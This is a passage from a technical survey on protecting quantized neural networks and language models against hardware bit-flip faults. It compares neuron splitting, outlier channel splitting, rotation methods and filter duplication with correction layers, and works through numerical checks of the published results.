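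The proof covers weights whose products are added in the same sum, as in an outgoing split. It doesn't fully apply to an incoming split, where ReLU acts on each part separately. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 and inputs 1 and 3 has a sum of 0, so it outputs 0. The quantization-aware split gives one part the weights 1 and −1 and the other part 2 and 0. Their sums are −2 and 2, which add up to 0, but ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the total output is 2. Swapping the two halves of the second weight gives sums of 1 and −1, and a total output of 1. Such errors occur only when the original sum is close enough to zero for rounding to give the parts sums of opposite sign. Engineers who split neurons this way should therefore test the rounded network, even if every pair of weights adds up correctly.

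A checker must also allow for rounding. The quantization-aware halves of a stored weight are either equal or differ by one, with the second half the larger, so any other difference indicates an error. However, a fault that changes 26 and 26 to 26 and 27 goes undetected, because the result is a valid split of 53. The checker must also compare the halves as numbers rather than bit by bit, because correct halves can differ in many bits. The halves of 63, for example, are 31 and 32, or 00011111 and 00100000, which differ in six bits.

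### From outlier channel splitting to 2-bit language models

Zhao and colleagues wanted to quantize trained networks, or convert their floating-point numbers to a few bits each, without retraining them. An outlier, a value far larger than the rest, widens the range the codes must cover and leaves few distinct codes for the ordinary values. The usual remedy is clipping, which reduces outliers to a chosen limit and so distorts the values that contribute most to the output.

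Outlier channel splitting, an alternative to clipping, finds the channel with the largest absolute value in a layer, duplicates it and divides the value between the copies. It repeats this until it has added the chosen fraction of channels. On the ImageNet photo collection with 5-bit weights, adding 2% more channels gave the Inception-V3 network an accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 40.5% for the best clipping method. For ResNet-50 the figures were 71.9% and 69.9%. Most of the benefit came from the first few splits, which remove the largest outliers. Park and Choi's Cell Division, published at about the same time, uses the same idea for weights.

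At eight bits, splitting had almost no benefit. ResNet-50 scored 75.4% without splitting or clipping and 75.7% with splitting, while VGG-16, another image network, did slightly worse with splitting. Zhao and colleagues treat most of the differences at this precision as noise. In int8, a designer who keeps the old scale to leave a spare bit therefore loses very little accuracy compared with refitting to a finer scale. At four bits or fewer, resolution is so limited that reserving a spare bit would reduce accuracy considerably.

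Splitting worked poorly on activations. With 6-bit activations, ResNet-50 reached about 63% accuracy with splitting and 73.5% with clipping. A trained network's weights are fixed, but the channel with the largest activation changes from one image to the next, so a sample of 512 training images showed only which channels were likely to contain outliers. Choosing the channels separately for each test image raised accuracy to 74.6%. Fault checks face the same uncertainty, since an activation range measured on sample images may be too narrow for an unusual input.

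SplitQuant, the 2025 method that sorts a layer's weights into three zero-padded layers, narrows value ranges differently. It finds the low, middle and high groups with k-means clustering, a standard way to sort numbers around a few centres, and gives each group its own scale. Song and Lin tested it on two versions of BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. With 2-bit weights, it raised accuracy from 86.5% to 89.8% at recognising emotions and from 96.2% to 98.3% at detecting spam, close to the 90.2% and 98.4% of the original 32-bit models. With 8-bit weights, the gains were 0.1 percentage points for emotions and zero for spam. The spam test used the same messages as the training, so its results support a comparison between methods but don't show how accurate the models would be on new messages. The three layers can take up 18.75% of the original model's size, compared with 6.25% for ordinary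 2-bit storage, but the extra values are all zeros, which special software could skip.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) return to splitting channels in *Bit-by-Bit*. They train language models for 2-bit weights by lowering the precision in stages, and split about 10% of the channels. They choose channels by the product of the overall size of a channel's activations and its largest weight, and split more of them in later layers, where errors have built up. Each weight w becomes (w − s/2)/2 and (w + s/2)/2, where s is the distance between neighbouring stored values. This is the quantization-aware split with weights measured in real units instead of codes.

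According to their error analysis, splitting a weight into two equal halves does not reduce its rounding error, even if the split lets engineers halve the step size s. Two equal codes can add up only to an even number of the new steps, and the old scale could already represent those values. Codes that may differ by one can also reach the values in between, which halves the average error. This is a drawback for fault detection, because precision improves only if the two copies are allowed to differ.

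In a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, splitting cut perplexity from 24.60 to 17.07 and raised memory use from 0.33 to 0.36 gigabytes. Choosing which channels to split by their largest weight alone cut perplexity only to 20.37, so it helps to know which inputs are large.

These three methods aim at precision, and their developers tested them on healthy hardware. Showing fault tolerance requires separate tests with injected faults. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) ran such tests on image networks in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* and found that bit errors do far more harm than quantization errors. Quantization schemes with the same accuracy also differed greatly in how well they withstood flipped bits. Limiting weights to a narrow range during training made networks considerably more robust, but Stutz and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because training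 under that limit spreads the weights out. Shrinking all the weights of a finished layer together with their scale would reduce the error from each flip, but it would shrink the layer's output by the same factor.

Extra scales can also cause trouble because, as Bacellar and colleagues note, a fault in a shared scale distorts every weight that uses it. Such faults are rare, since a 32-bit scale makes up only 0.04% of the stored bits in a layer of 10,000 int8 weights, but a check on the codes would not detect them.

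### Spreading values by rotation

Rotation also reduces large values, but it adds no neurons. It mixes the channels that a layer already has. In the simplest case, it replaces two inputs a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. An outlier of 6 next to a zero becomes two values of about 4.24. The matching change to the weights keeps the result the same:

XW = (XR)(RᵀW),

where X holds the inputs, W the weights and R the rotation. R times its transpose Rᵀ is the identity matrix, so the two changes cancel in exact arithmetic. Repeating the mixing d times spreads one channel over 2ᵈ coordinates and divides its size in each by 2 to the power d/2.

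Researchers first used rotations to make language models easier to quantize. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) adapts them to protect against flipped bits. Liu and Chen began with OPT-125M, a small language model with int8 weights, and flipped each bit in its linear layers with a probability of 3 in 10,000. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but in 26 (5.2%) it rose above 100, which they count as catastrophic. The worst trial reached 6,442.

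Liu and Chen traced representative failures to weights on a single input channel. Its activations reached about 6, while those of neighbouring channels mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The layer multiplies a weight's error by the activation, so an error on this channel does at least 30 times as much damage as the same error on a typical neighbour. Flipping the sign bit of one weight on this channel raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480.

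Liu and Chen's method, called Rotated Robustness, measures each channel's largest activation on sample text and mixes the channels with the largest activations most thoroughly. An activation of 6 spread over 512 coordinates contributes about 0.27 to each. Splitting the channel would take 23 copies to reach a value that low. Other channels' contributions can add to the 0.27, so Liu and Chen don't claim a fixed limit on the rotated values.

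Rotation and splitting also differ in their effect on the average error. When flips are rare, the main term in Bacellar and colleagues' formula is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs. Rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so with the same scale it does little to reduce the expected squared error. It replaces rare, very large errors with common small ones, which suits language models because they tolerate small errors well. Splitting an activation into k equal parts divides its contribution to the sum by k. Splitting also produces duplicates that a checker can compare, whereas rotated coordinates mix many channels and have no duplicates.

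Liu and Chen then ran 1,000 random-flip trials on each of four larger models, at the same flip rate:

| Model | Unprotected trials above 100 | Highest perplexity, unprotected | Protected trials above 100 | Highest perplexity, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2% | 225.89 | 0 | 15.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1% | 152.54 | 0 | 12.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1% | 933.57 | 0 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | about 32,500 | 0 | 8.43 |

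The result for Qwen2.5-7B is the most convincing, with 34 failures before rotation and none after. The other models went from one or two failures to none, but a true failure rate of 0.3% would also produce no failures in 1,000 trials about one time in 20, so the highest perplexities are better evidence for those models. An ordinary rotation designed for quantization did just as well in these trials, so the protection against random flips comes from rotation in general.

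The special design made more difference against deliberate flips, where an attacker who knows the model chooses the most damaging bits. Without protection, all eight models Liu and Chen tested exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 such flips. With Rotated Robustness, six stayed below that level for all 100 flips in the test, while OPT-125M lasted 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted 99. The ordinary rotation matched this on five models but failed after 40 to 80 flips on the three smallest. The choice of which channels to mix most also mattered. Assigning the same amount of mixing to channels at random raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B after 100 flips from 5.31 to about 181,000.

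The weights need to be rotated only once, before use, but the activations must be rotated every time the model runs. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the four models that Liu and Chen timed took 5.2% to 14.1% longer to process a prompt and 0.5% to 9.8% longer to generate each token. Storage grew by less than 0.6%. Most of the delay comes from moving data and starting extra GPU operations, since rotation adds only about 0.56% to the arithmetic for a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs.

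The rotated weights have to be quantized again, so rounding makes the protected int8 model differ from the original. *SignRot* (2026) found that if one channel outweighs all the others combined, the rotated values gather in two clusters, which are hard to quantize at four bits. Liu and Chen tested bit flips only in the int8 weights of linear layers, not in the scales, word embeddings, normalisation parameters or stored description of the rotation.

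## Splitting critical neurons and correcting the pair

In June 2023, Ahmadilivani and colleagues presented a neuron-splitting method that protects only the critical neurons, those whose errors are most likely to change a network's answer. Before the network goes into use, their software scores every neuron and splits the high-scoring ones into two half-scale parts. While the network runs, a small circuit combines the two outputs with a bitwise AND and writes the result back to both. They aim to match TMR while adding one neuron instead of two for each critical neuron.

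### The accelerator and its faults

The method assumes that the network runs on an accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks. A grid of processing elements multiplies and adds, and other circuits apply the activation function, pooling and normalisation. Buffers hold the inputs, weights, biases and outputs, and a controller moves data between them. Ahmadilivani and colleagues assume that faults occur only in the computing circuits, so the stored weights are correct but the output buffer may receive wrong activations.

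The design adds one component, a Lightweight Correction Unit next to the output buffer. After each layer, the controller sends the outputs of the split neurons to this unit and puts the corrected values back before the next layer starts. The processing elements need no changes because they run the split network like any other. Only the controller has to track which neurons are split.

This scheme treats an error as a change to one neuron's finished output, an idea that comes from an earlier method for 32-bit floating-point networks. In *DeepVigor*, Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues (2023) argue that such errors cover most faults inside the multiply-and-add circuits and many in weights and inputs. They assume that only one neuron is wrong in each run, and they test with single flipped bits because earlier work found that protection against single flips also covers most multiple flips. The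 later gate-level GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues gives reason to doubt both assumptions for permanent faults, since one defect often corrupted a large part of a result.

### Scoring neurons by vulnerability

The score is called the Neuron Vulnerability Factor (NVF). It estimates the probability that a flipped bit in a neuron's output changes the network's classification:

NVF = vulnerable bits ÷ (number of inputs × bits per output) × 100%.

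A bit is vulnerable for a given input if flipping it makes the network choose a different class from the one it chooses without the fault, even if the fault-free choice is wrong.

For int8 networks, the software goes through every neuron and every training image. It begins with a quick test based on the function

L = sigmoid[(Eₜ − E₁) + … + (Eₜ − E_N)],

where Eₜ is the score of the class that the fault-free network chooses and E₁ to E_N are the scores of all the classes. If the gradient of L with respect to the neuron's output is zero, the software skips that image. A gradient describes only small changes, so a zero doesn't strictly prove that a large error would be harmless.

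Otherwise, the software searches for the smallest positive error and the smallest negative error that change the classification. Suppose these are +20 and −50. An upward flip of the bit worth 32, 64 or 128 adds at least 20, so three of the eight bits are vulnerable to upward flips. Only the bits worth 64 and 128 can lower the value by 50 or more, so two are vulnerable to downward flips. The average is 2.5 out of eight, or 31%. Averaging this percentage over all the images gives the neuron's NVF.

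This shortcut gives upward and downward flips equal weight. In the original DeepVigor method, the software flips each output's actual bits, so it counts only changes that can occur. The bits of a small ReLU output are mostly zeros, which can only flip upwards, so the int8 version may give downward flips too much weight.

The printed algorithm also contains a step that looks wrong. To convert an error size into a bit position, it takes the square root, rounds down and, for positive errors, adds 1. Since the place values are powers of two, the step needs a base-2 logarithm. The table compares the two for positive errors, numbering the bits from 0 on the right, as the paper does when it describes the correction:

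| Smallest harmful error | Lowest place value that reaches it | Correct bit | With a base-2 logarithm | With a square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 32 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 32 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 50 | 64 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 100 | 128 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The two formulas agree for most errors up to 24 and then diverge. For errors of 64 or more, the square root gives positions 9 to 12, which don't exist in an eight-bit number. Taken literally, the square-root formula would give too low a score to neurons that only large errors can disrupt.

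*Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks* (Ahmadilivani, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, has a logarithm in place of the square root but gives no base. Base 2 is the only sensible reading, because the natural logarithm of 100 would lead to bit 5, which is worth only 32. The square root is therefore probably a misprint. But the thesis repeats the 2023 neuron counts unchanged, so the two versions don't settle which formula the software used. Even with the logarithm, the algorithm has smaller inconsistencies. It adds 1 for positive errors but not for negative ones, and its final sum runs over positions 1 to 8 instead of 0 to 7.

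A mistake in this step would affect which neurons the software selects, but not how well the correction works on them. The underlying search for harmful error sizes has better support. In the DeepVigor tests, the predicted ranges were 99.9% to 100% accurate, even on images the analysis had not used. Ahmadilivani also used the ranges to shorten simulations of faults in the first layer of a 16-bit network. Of 964 faults, 77.48% needed no further simulation once their effect on the neuron's output was known.

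The 2023 experiments used three networks. MLP-7 is a fully connected network with seven layers, and LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network. Both classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The number of critical neurons depends heavily on the chosen threshold:

| NVF of at least | MLP-7 | LeNet-5 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
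| 0% (all neurons) | 2,816 | 4,684 | 103,168 |
| 5% | 2,513 (89.2%) | 4,380 (93.5%) | 46,322 (44.9%) |
| 10% | 1,382 (49.1%) | 1,659 (35.4%) | 15,818 (15.3%) |
| 15% | 903 (32.1%) | 222 (4.7%) | 5,171 (5.0%) |
| 20% | 503 (17.9%) | 187 (4.0%) | 622 (0.6%) |
| 30% | 184 (6.5%) | 3 (0.06%) | 232 (0.2%) |
| 40% | 26 (0.9%) | 0 | 56 (0.05%) |

No neuron reached 50%. In AlexNet, lowering the threshold from 20% to 15% increases the number of neurons to protect about eightfold.

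### How the AND correction works

The software halves a critical neuron's incoming weights and bias, makes two such parts and leaves the outgoing weights alone, which preserves the output of a ReLU neuron apart from rounding. The correction unit then does three things with the two 8-bit outputs:

1. It combines them with a bitwise AND, so a bit in the result is 1 only if it is 1 in both outputs.
2. It sets bit 6, the top magnitude bit, to 0, because a halved output should never need it.
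3. It writes the result back to both places in the output buffer.

Two copies can't show which one is wrong, so the AND sets every bit on which they differ to 0. Ahmadilivani and colleagues justify this by their observation that flips from 0 to 1 do much more harm than flips from 1 to 0. An upward flip enlarges the activation and the error spreads to later layers, whereas they found that downward flips are masked. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) repeats the point, citing earlier work. The difference makes sense for ReLU outputs, because a downward flip can remove at most the output's existing value, while an upward flip of bit 6 adds 64 however small the output was.

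The cases below apply the published rule to a neuron whose correct output is 80, split into two copies that should each output 40 (00101000 in binary). These calculations and the other failure cases in the rest of this section are analysis of the design, not experimental results.

| What goes wrong | The two outputs | Total without correction | Value written to both | Total after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
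| nothing | 40, 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| bit 6 flips up in one copy | 104, 40 | 144 | 40 | 80 |
| sign bit flips up in one copy | −88, 40 | −48 | 40 | 80 |
| bit 5 flips down in one copy | 8, 40 | 48 | 8 | 16 |
| one copy becomes zero | 0, 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| bit 6 flips up in both copies | 104, 104 | 208 | 40 | 80 |
| bit 4 flips up in both copies | 56, 56 | 112 | 56 | 112 |

The AND exactly repairs one or more upward flips, as long as no bit is wrong in both copies. But it makes every downward flip worse, because it clears the same bit in the healthy copy. When bit 5 flips down in one copy, the pair is short by 32 without the correction and by 64 with it.

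On average, correction still reduces the error. If each of the eight bits in one copy is equally likely to flip, the mean error size without correction is 255/8, or about 31.9. With correction, only flips of bits that were 1 cause an error, and its size is twice the bit's place value. Those place values add up to the copy's value v, so the mean error is 2v/8. For v = 40 that is 10, and for the largest permitted value, 63, it is 15.75. A split neuron has two outputs that can fail instead of one, but even when doubled, these figures stay below 31.9. TMR would reduce the error to zero in all these single-copy cases.

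Clearing bit 6 helps much less often. A correct half has a 0 in that bit, and the AND leaves a 1 only if both copies have a 1, so clearing the bit helps only when both copies have it wrong. The experiments flipped one bit at a time, so if every fault-free half stayed below 64, clearing bit 6 cannot have corrected any flip injected into a split neuron's output.

Wrong results from an adder or multiplier are harder to correct than flipped bits because carries can change several bits at once. If one copy outputs 48 instead of 40, the AND of 00110000 and 00101000 is 00100000, or 32. The corrected total is then 64, which is further from the correct 80 than the uncorrected 88. If the faulty copy outputs 31, the AND gives 8, which is smaller than either input. Choosing the smaller output would give 40 in the first case and 31 in the second. For a single flip in the magnitude bits of a non-negative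 output, this rule gives the same result as the AND. *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (2024), a later paper from the same group, uses this rule when duplicating whole filters.

The zero case also matters because zeros were common among the wrong values in the gate-level GPU simulation. If a fault sets one half of a split neuron to zero, the other half still contributes its value when no correction is applied, but the AND sets that half to zero too.

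### What the experiments found

Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped one random bit in the output of one random neuron, ran the whole test set with that fault, and recorded the accuracy. They repeated this thousands of times for each network. The number of repetitions comes from a standard sampling formula for a 95% confidence level and a 1% margin of error:

n = N / [1 + 0.01² × (N − 1) / (1.96² × 0.5²)],

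where N is the number of output bits in the network. Eight bits for each neuron give about 6,730 faults for MLP-7, 7,640 for LeNet-5 and 9,490 for AlexNet, so the numbers in the experiment match the formula after rounding up.

The NVF threshold was set at 20% because this kept accuracy loss below 5% in all three networks. A fault is critical here if it changes a classification from the one the fault-free network gives.

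| | MLP-7 | LeNet-5 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without faults | 70.1% | 89.1% | 62.9% |
| Bit flips injected | 6,750 | 7,650 | 9,500 |
| Neurons protected | 17.86% | 3.99% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy loss with protection | 4.86% | 3.88% | 1.56% |
| Accuracy loss, unprotected ÷ protected | 2.14 | 3.38 | 3.36 |
| Critical faults, unprotected ÷ protected | 1.85 | 2.78 | 1.97 |
| Neurons in the split network | 3,319 | 4,871 | 103,790 |
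| Neurons with selective TMR | 3,822 | 5,058 | 104,412 |

Selective TMR, which triplicates the same critical neurons and takes a vote, gave very similar accuracy and numbers of critical faults to splitting the neurons and combining each pair with an AND, at every threshold. TMR also corrects downward flips, while the AND makes them worse. The similar results therefore support the claim that downward flips seldom changed an answer in these networks.

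The networks tested have low accuracy. LeNet-5 normally classifies about 99% of MNIST digits correctly, and the AlexNet in the DeepVigor study reached 72.73% on CIFAR-10, almost ten points more than the AlexNet here. A poorly trained network often has small gaps between its top scores, so errors may change its answers more easily than in a well-trained one. The paper also doesn't give the accuracy of the split networks without faults, which would show how much rounding and clearing the bit reduce accuracy on their own.

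A more serious problem is that the gains reported for the two convolutional networks are too large for the number of neurons protected, if the faults were spread evenly over all neurons. In AlexNet, about 57 of the 9,500 faults (0.6%) would then have hit protected neurons. Even if each of these had reduced accuracy from 62.9% to zero, correcting them all would have improved the average by only about 0.4 percentage points. According to the reported ratio, the average loss fell from about 5.2 to 1.56 points, an improvement of almost 3.7. For LeNet-5, the greatest possible improvement is about 3.6 points, but the reported one is about 9.2. For MLP-7, the reported improvement of 5.5 points is within the limit of 12.5. Splitting changes the share of faults that land on unprotected neurons, but by far too little to explain the discrepancies.

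One possible explanation is how the paper counts neurons. LeNet-5 has only a few hundred channels and fully connected neurons, so the paper's count of 4,684 must include every position in each channel's output map. But an accelerator that runs the split network as an ordinary convolution has to copy a whole channel to split any neuron in it. If the experiments did that, the protection covered many more neurons than the table indicates. The gains would then be plausible, but the networks would have grown by more than the reported amounts. Alternatively, the faults may have been concentrated in critical neurons. The published description isn't detailed enough to confirm either explanation, so the MLP-7 results are the safest to rely on.

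### The saving compared with TMR

The claim that splitting has half the overhead of TMR refers to added neurons. In MLP-7, splitting adds 503 neurons and TMR adds 1,006. Ahmadilivani and colleagues also report that splitting reduces total network size compared with TMR by 15.15% for MLP-7, 3.84% for LeNet-5 and 0.6% for AlexNet. They divide the difference in size by the size of the split network, but a reduction from TMR should be divided by the size of the TMR network. For MLP-7, this changes the result from 503/3,319, or 15.15%, to 503/3,822, or 13.2%. The corrected figure is 3.7% for LeNet-5 and, after rounding, still 0.6% for AlexNet.

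Neuron count is also only a rough measure of overhead. In a fully connected layer, splitting a critical neuron with n incoming and m outgoing weights adds n + m + 1 stored numbers. TMR adds two copies of the neuron, or 2(n + 1) numbers, but the next layer doesn't change because the vote produces a single output. With 512 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, splitting adds 769 numbers and TMR adds 1,026, so splitting saves 25% rather than the 50% obtained by counting neurons. With 256 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, splitting still adds 769, but TMR adds only 514.

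A different correction unit could avoid the outgoing copies. After correction the two halves are equal and no larger than 63, so the unit could store twice that value, at most 126, as a single int8 output. The next layer would then keep its original weights.

The correction unit needs only an AND gate for each bit and a fixed 0, but each correction requires the controller to read two values and write two back. The paper gives no measurements of chip area, energy or running time.

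### Negative values and zero points

The correction rule is safe only if the number format gives non-negative outputs a leading 0. In two's complement, −3 is 11111101. Clearing bit 6 gives 10111101, which is −67. Two healthy copies of −3 should total −6, but they total −134 after the unit processes them.

The AND also returns the wrong copy when the sign bit of a negative number flips. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes that this flip turns a small negative number into a large positive one. For −3, changing the sign bit from 1 to 0 gives 125. The usual argument for the AND fails here because a flip from 1 to 0 greatly increases the value. The AND of −3 and 125 is 125, and clearing bit 6 reduces it to 61, for a total of 122.

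ReLU removes negative numbers, but leaky ReLU does not, and the scores in a network's last layer often have no activation function. In the 2023 paper's worked example, the unit receives 11010101 and 11010001, which both have the sign bit set, and outputs 10010001. In two's complement, this turns −43 and −47 into −111. The example makes sense in a sign-and-magnitude format, where the last seven bits hold the size of the number and the correction turns −85 and −81 into −17.

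The experiments used TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's software for running networks on small devices, which is now called LiteRT. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* uses two's complement, and it adds a further complication called a zero point. This is the integer code that stands for a real value of zero:

real value = (code − zero point) × scale.

Weights always have a zero point of 0, but activations may have any zero point from −128 to 127. *LLM.int8()* (2022) notes that ReLU outputs would never use the negative codes with a zero point of 0. Shifting the zero point makes the full range available. The formula in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (Wu, Judd and colleagues, 2020) gives a zero point of −128 for any range that starts at 0. In a TFLite model posted on Google's developer forum, in *Extract Quantization parameters used for convolution layer weights*,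 the outputs of the listed convolution and dense layers both have this zero point.

With a zero point of −128, the correction unit corrupts fault-free values. Suppose a neuron's output is 160 steps above zero, so each half is 80. The stored code for each half is 80 − 128 = −48, or 11010000. Clearing bit 6 leaves 10010000, or −112, which represents only 16 steps above zero. The two halves then total 32 steps instead of 160.

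This format also has a spare bit, but in a different position. Halved outputs lie between 0 and 127 steps above zero, so their codes run from −128 to −1 and the sign bit is always 1. A suitable correction unit would set the sign bit to 1 and apply the AND to the other seven bits. Designers could also choose a zero point of 0 for the activations. Wu and colleagues found that int8 quantization without a shifted zero point was accurate enough for every network they studied, so this choice need not reduce accuracy much. The 2023 paper doesn't mention zero points, but its statement that flips from 0 to 1 enlarge activations fits a zero point of 0, and its PyTorch implementation may have used one.

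### Rounding and the need for identical copies

The AND works properly only if the two fault-free outputs are identical. The quantization-aware split breaks this condition. An output of 63 could become 31 and 32, which share no 1 bits, so the AND is 0 and the neuron's whole output is lost even when there is no fault.

Both halves must therefore round in the same direction. If they round up, every odd weight w becomes two equal weights that total w + 1. The inputs from a preceding ReLU layer are non-negative when the zero point is 0, so these errors all push the sum the same way and can't cancel. The total error is the sum of the inputs with odd weights.

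LiteRT lets engineers avoid this because each channel or fully connected neuron can have its own weight scale. They can halve that scale and leave the integer weights unchanged. The bias scale is the product of the input and weight scales, so it halves too. Each part then keeps the original integer weights and bias and computes exactly half the original sum, so only the output is rounded. An output of 81 becomes two outputs of 41, which total 82. The activations of a layer share one scale, so the outputs keep their original units and the range they leave unused remains available for checking.

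Rounding and saturation can also push a healthy half's output above 63, and the correction unit then corrupts it by clearing bit 6. If an output of 127 is split into two halves that each round up to 64, both become 0. If the original neuron's sum is 200, each half outputs 100, the correction changes this to 36, and the total is 72 instead of 127. Capping each half's output at 63 would prevent both failures, but the paper's design doesn't include this limit.

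### Faults that reach both copies

The AND can't repair an error that reaches both copies, such as a wrong value from an earlier layer or a fault in a processing element that computes both halves. For example, if that element's output wire is stuck at 1 in bit 4, both copies of 40 become 56, and so does the result of the AND. The drawing of the method shows the halves on different processing elements, which avoids this problem. But Ahmadilivani and colleagues leave the assignment to the accelerator's existing mapping software, so an engineer would have to make sure that the software keeps the halves on separate elements.

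Halving the values adds protection only against shared faults in bit 6. Clearing that bit also limits some errors from earlier layers, but it doesn't restore the correct values. If an error raises both halves from 40 to 70, clearing bit 6 reduces each to 6, so the total is 12 instead of 80.

The correction unit can also fail. It writes its result to both halves of the split neuron, so an error in that result is counted twice. If bit 4 of its output flips from 0 to 1, two copies of 40 become two copies of 56, and the total is 112 instead of 80. The unit is tiny compared with a grid of processing elements, so random faults should rarely hit it. A permanent fault would be more serious because every split neuron in every layer passes through the same gates. The experiments injected faults only into neuron outputs, so they didn't test faults in the correction unit or bit flips in the output buffer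 after correction.

### The same correction with full-size copies

An outgoing split would give the same protection against single flips without halving the neuron's output. Both copies would keep the original incoming weights and output 80, and the correction unit would apply the AND without clearing any bit. It would repair upward flips as before. If bit 6 flipped from 1 to 0 in one copy, the AND would change both outputs to 16, the same result as when bit 5 flips from 1 to 0 in a half-size copy.

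The rounding problem would also disappear, because the copies' outputs are equal and their outgoing weights can therefore differ by one. A weight of 3 becomes 1 and 2, and 1 × 80 + 2 × 80 = 3 × 80. Outputs up to 127 would need no new limit, healthy negative values would pass through unchanged, and the fault-free network would give exactly the same results as the original. The designer would lose only the spare bit and its protection against a bit 6 error in both copies.

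## Duplicating filters with a correction layer

The AND correction from 2023 needs a special circuit next to a chip's output buffer, which engineers can't add to a ready-made GPU or processor. In 2024, *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, from the same research group, moved the correction into the network itself. The method duplicates the most vulnerable filters in a trained convolutional network (a filter is the set of weights behind one output channel) and adds layers that compare the copies. The larger network can run on any hardware that runs ordinary network software.

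The 2023 experiments flipped bits in the int8 outputs of neurons, whereas the 2024 method protects against faults in weights stored in memory as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Both copies of a filter keep their full-size weights. The correction layer passes on only one output for each pair, so the next layer's weights don't have to change.

### How the method ranks filters

For one input image, the vulnerability score of a filter is

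V = Σᵢ [ Σ_w (∂(Zᵢ − Zₜ)/∂w)² ] ÷ (Zᵢ − Zₜ)².

Zₜ is the network's score for its top class, and Zᵢ stands for the score of each other class. The inner sum runs over the filter's weights w and measures how strongly small changes in them move the gap between Zₜ and Zᵢ. Dividing by the squared gap gives more importance to classes that score close to the top one. If a class trails by 2 and the gap changes by 0.5 per unit of some weight, that weight adds 0.25/4 = 0.0625 to the filter's score. If the class trails by 1, the same weight adds 0.25.

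The formula adapts one that *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) applied to neuron outputs. It comes from a bound on how often small random noise changes a network's answer, but a flipped exponent bit causes a much larger change. *HarDNN* also compared six quick scores with rankings from fault injection, and the average size of the gradient, which is simpler to calculate, came closest overall. The 2024 ranking is therefore fast but probably not the most accurate one available.

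### What the correction layer does

Before the network goes into use, software runs the training images through it and records the smallest and largest value in each output channel. A correction layer after every convolutional or fully connected layer then applies these rules to each output value:

1. If a value is NaN, replace it with 0.
2. If two copies differ but both are within the normal range, keep the smaller.
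3. If only one copy is within the range, keep that one.
4. If both copies are outside the range, output 0.
5. If a channel has no copy and its value is outside the range, output 0.

The method always duplicates every neuron in the last layer, because an error there would directly affect the answer.

Ahmadilivani illustrates the rules in the 2025 thesis with a filter that has the weights 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5. For the inputs 3, 1, 0 and 5, its correct output is −1, and the normal range is −1.5 to 4.7. If a fault changes the 0.3 to 1.5 in one copy, that copy outputs 2.6. Both values are in range, so the layer keeps the smaller, −1. If the fault changes the weight to 3.8, the copy outputs 9.5, which is out of range, and the layer again keeps −1. (The thesis prints this weight as −3.8, but only 3.8 gives 9.5.)

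The second rule fails when a fault makes an output too small. If the correct value is 2 and the faulty copy gives 0.5, the layer keeps 0.5, as it would without a second copy. Like the AND correction, the rule relies on hidden layers tolerating values that are too small. In the last layer, it corrects an inflated score for a wrong class but not a reduced score for the right one.

### Fault rates and the role of range checks

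The 2024 experiments used AlexNet and VGG-11 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The team flipped random bits in the parameters of every layer, including the correction layers, and averaged the accuracy loss over 1,000 trials. Without protection, the networks failed at very low fault rates. Flipping about 15 of VGG-11's 295 million bits reduced its accuracy by 24 percentage points.

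The team first compared duplication with triplication plus a majority vote, without range checks on filters that had no copies. They flipped one in every 10,000 bits in AlexNet. Duplication protected accuracy about as well as triplication and needed 100% extra memory instead of 200%. But it worked well only when every filter had a copy, which increased running time by up to 83%.

The high fault rate favored duplication in this comparison. A filter with 1,000 weights has 32,000 bits, so at this rate it contains 3.2 flipped bits on average, and only about 4% of such filters have none. At least two of three copies would be intact in only about one case in 200. The voter therefore seldom finds two matching values, and when it doesn't, it takes the smallest of the three, much as the correction layer does. If faults were rarer, triplication would usually have two good copies and could also repair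 outputs that are too small.

The team then added range checks to every channel. Without any duplication, these checks kept accuracy losses below 4 percentage points at fault rates of 1 in 10,000 for AlexNet, 1 in 20,000 for VGG-11 and 1 in 100,000 for VGG-16. They made the networks up to 11.4% slower. Duplicating the most vulnerable 15% of filters as well reduced the remaining losses by 17% for AlexNet, 38% for VGG-11 and 24% for VGG-16, which is at most about 1.5 percentage points. It increased running time by 6.7% to 12% compared with range checks alone.

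Most of the protection at these settings therefore comes from the range checks. They work well because a flipped exponent bit can make a 32-bit floating-point number enormous, which can't happen in int8. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues pointed out in *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* (2021) that range checks are of limited use in int8 networks, because normal values already fill most of the format's range. Copying 15% of the filters may therefore give an int8 network much less protection.

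### Pruning before duplication

To make room for the copies, the 2024 method first prunes the network, using the same vulnerability score to find and remove the least important filters. It then retrains the network for ten passes through the training data. Retraining changes the weights, so the software recalculates the scores before choosing which filters to copy. The team looked for the smallest network whose accuracy stayed within one point of the original.

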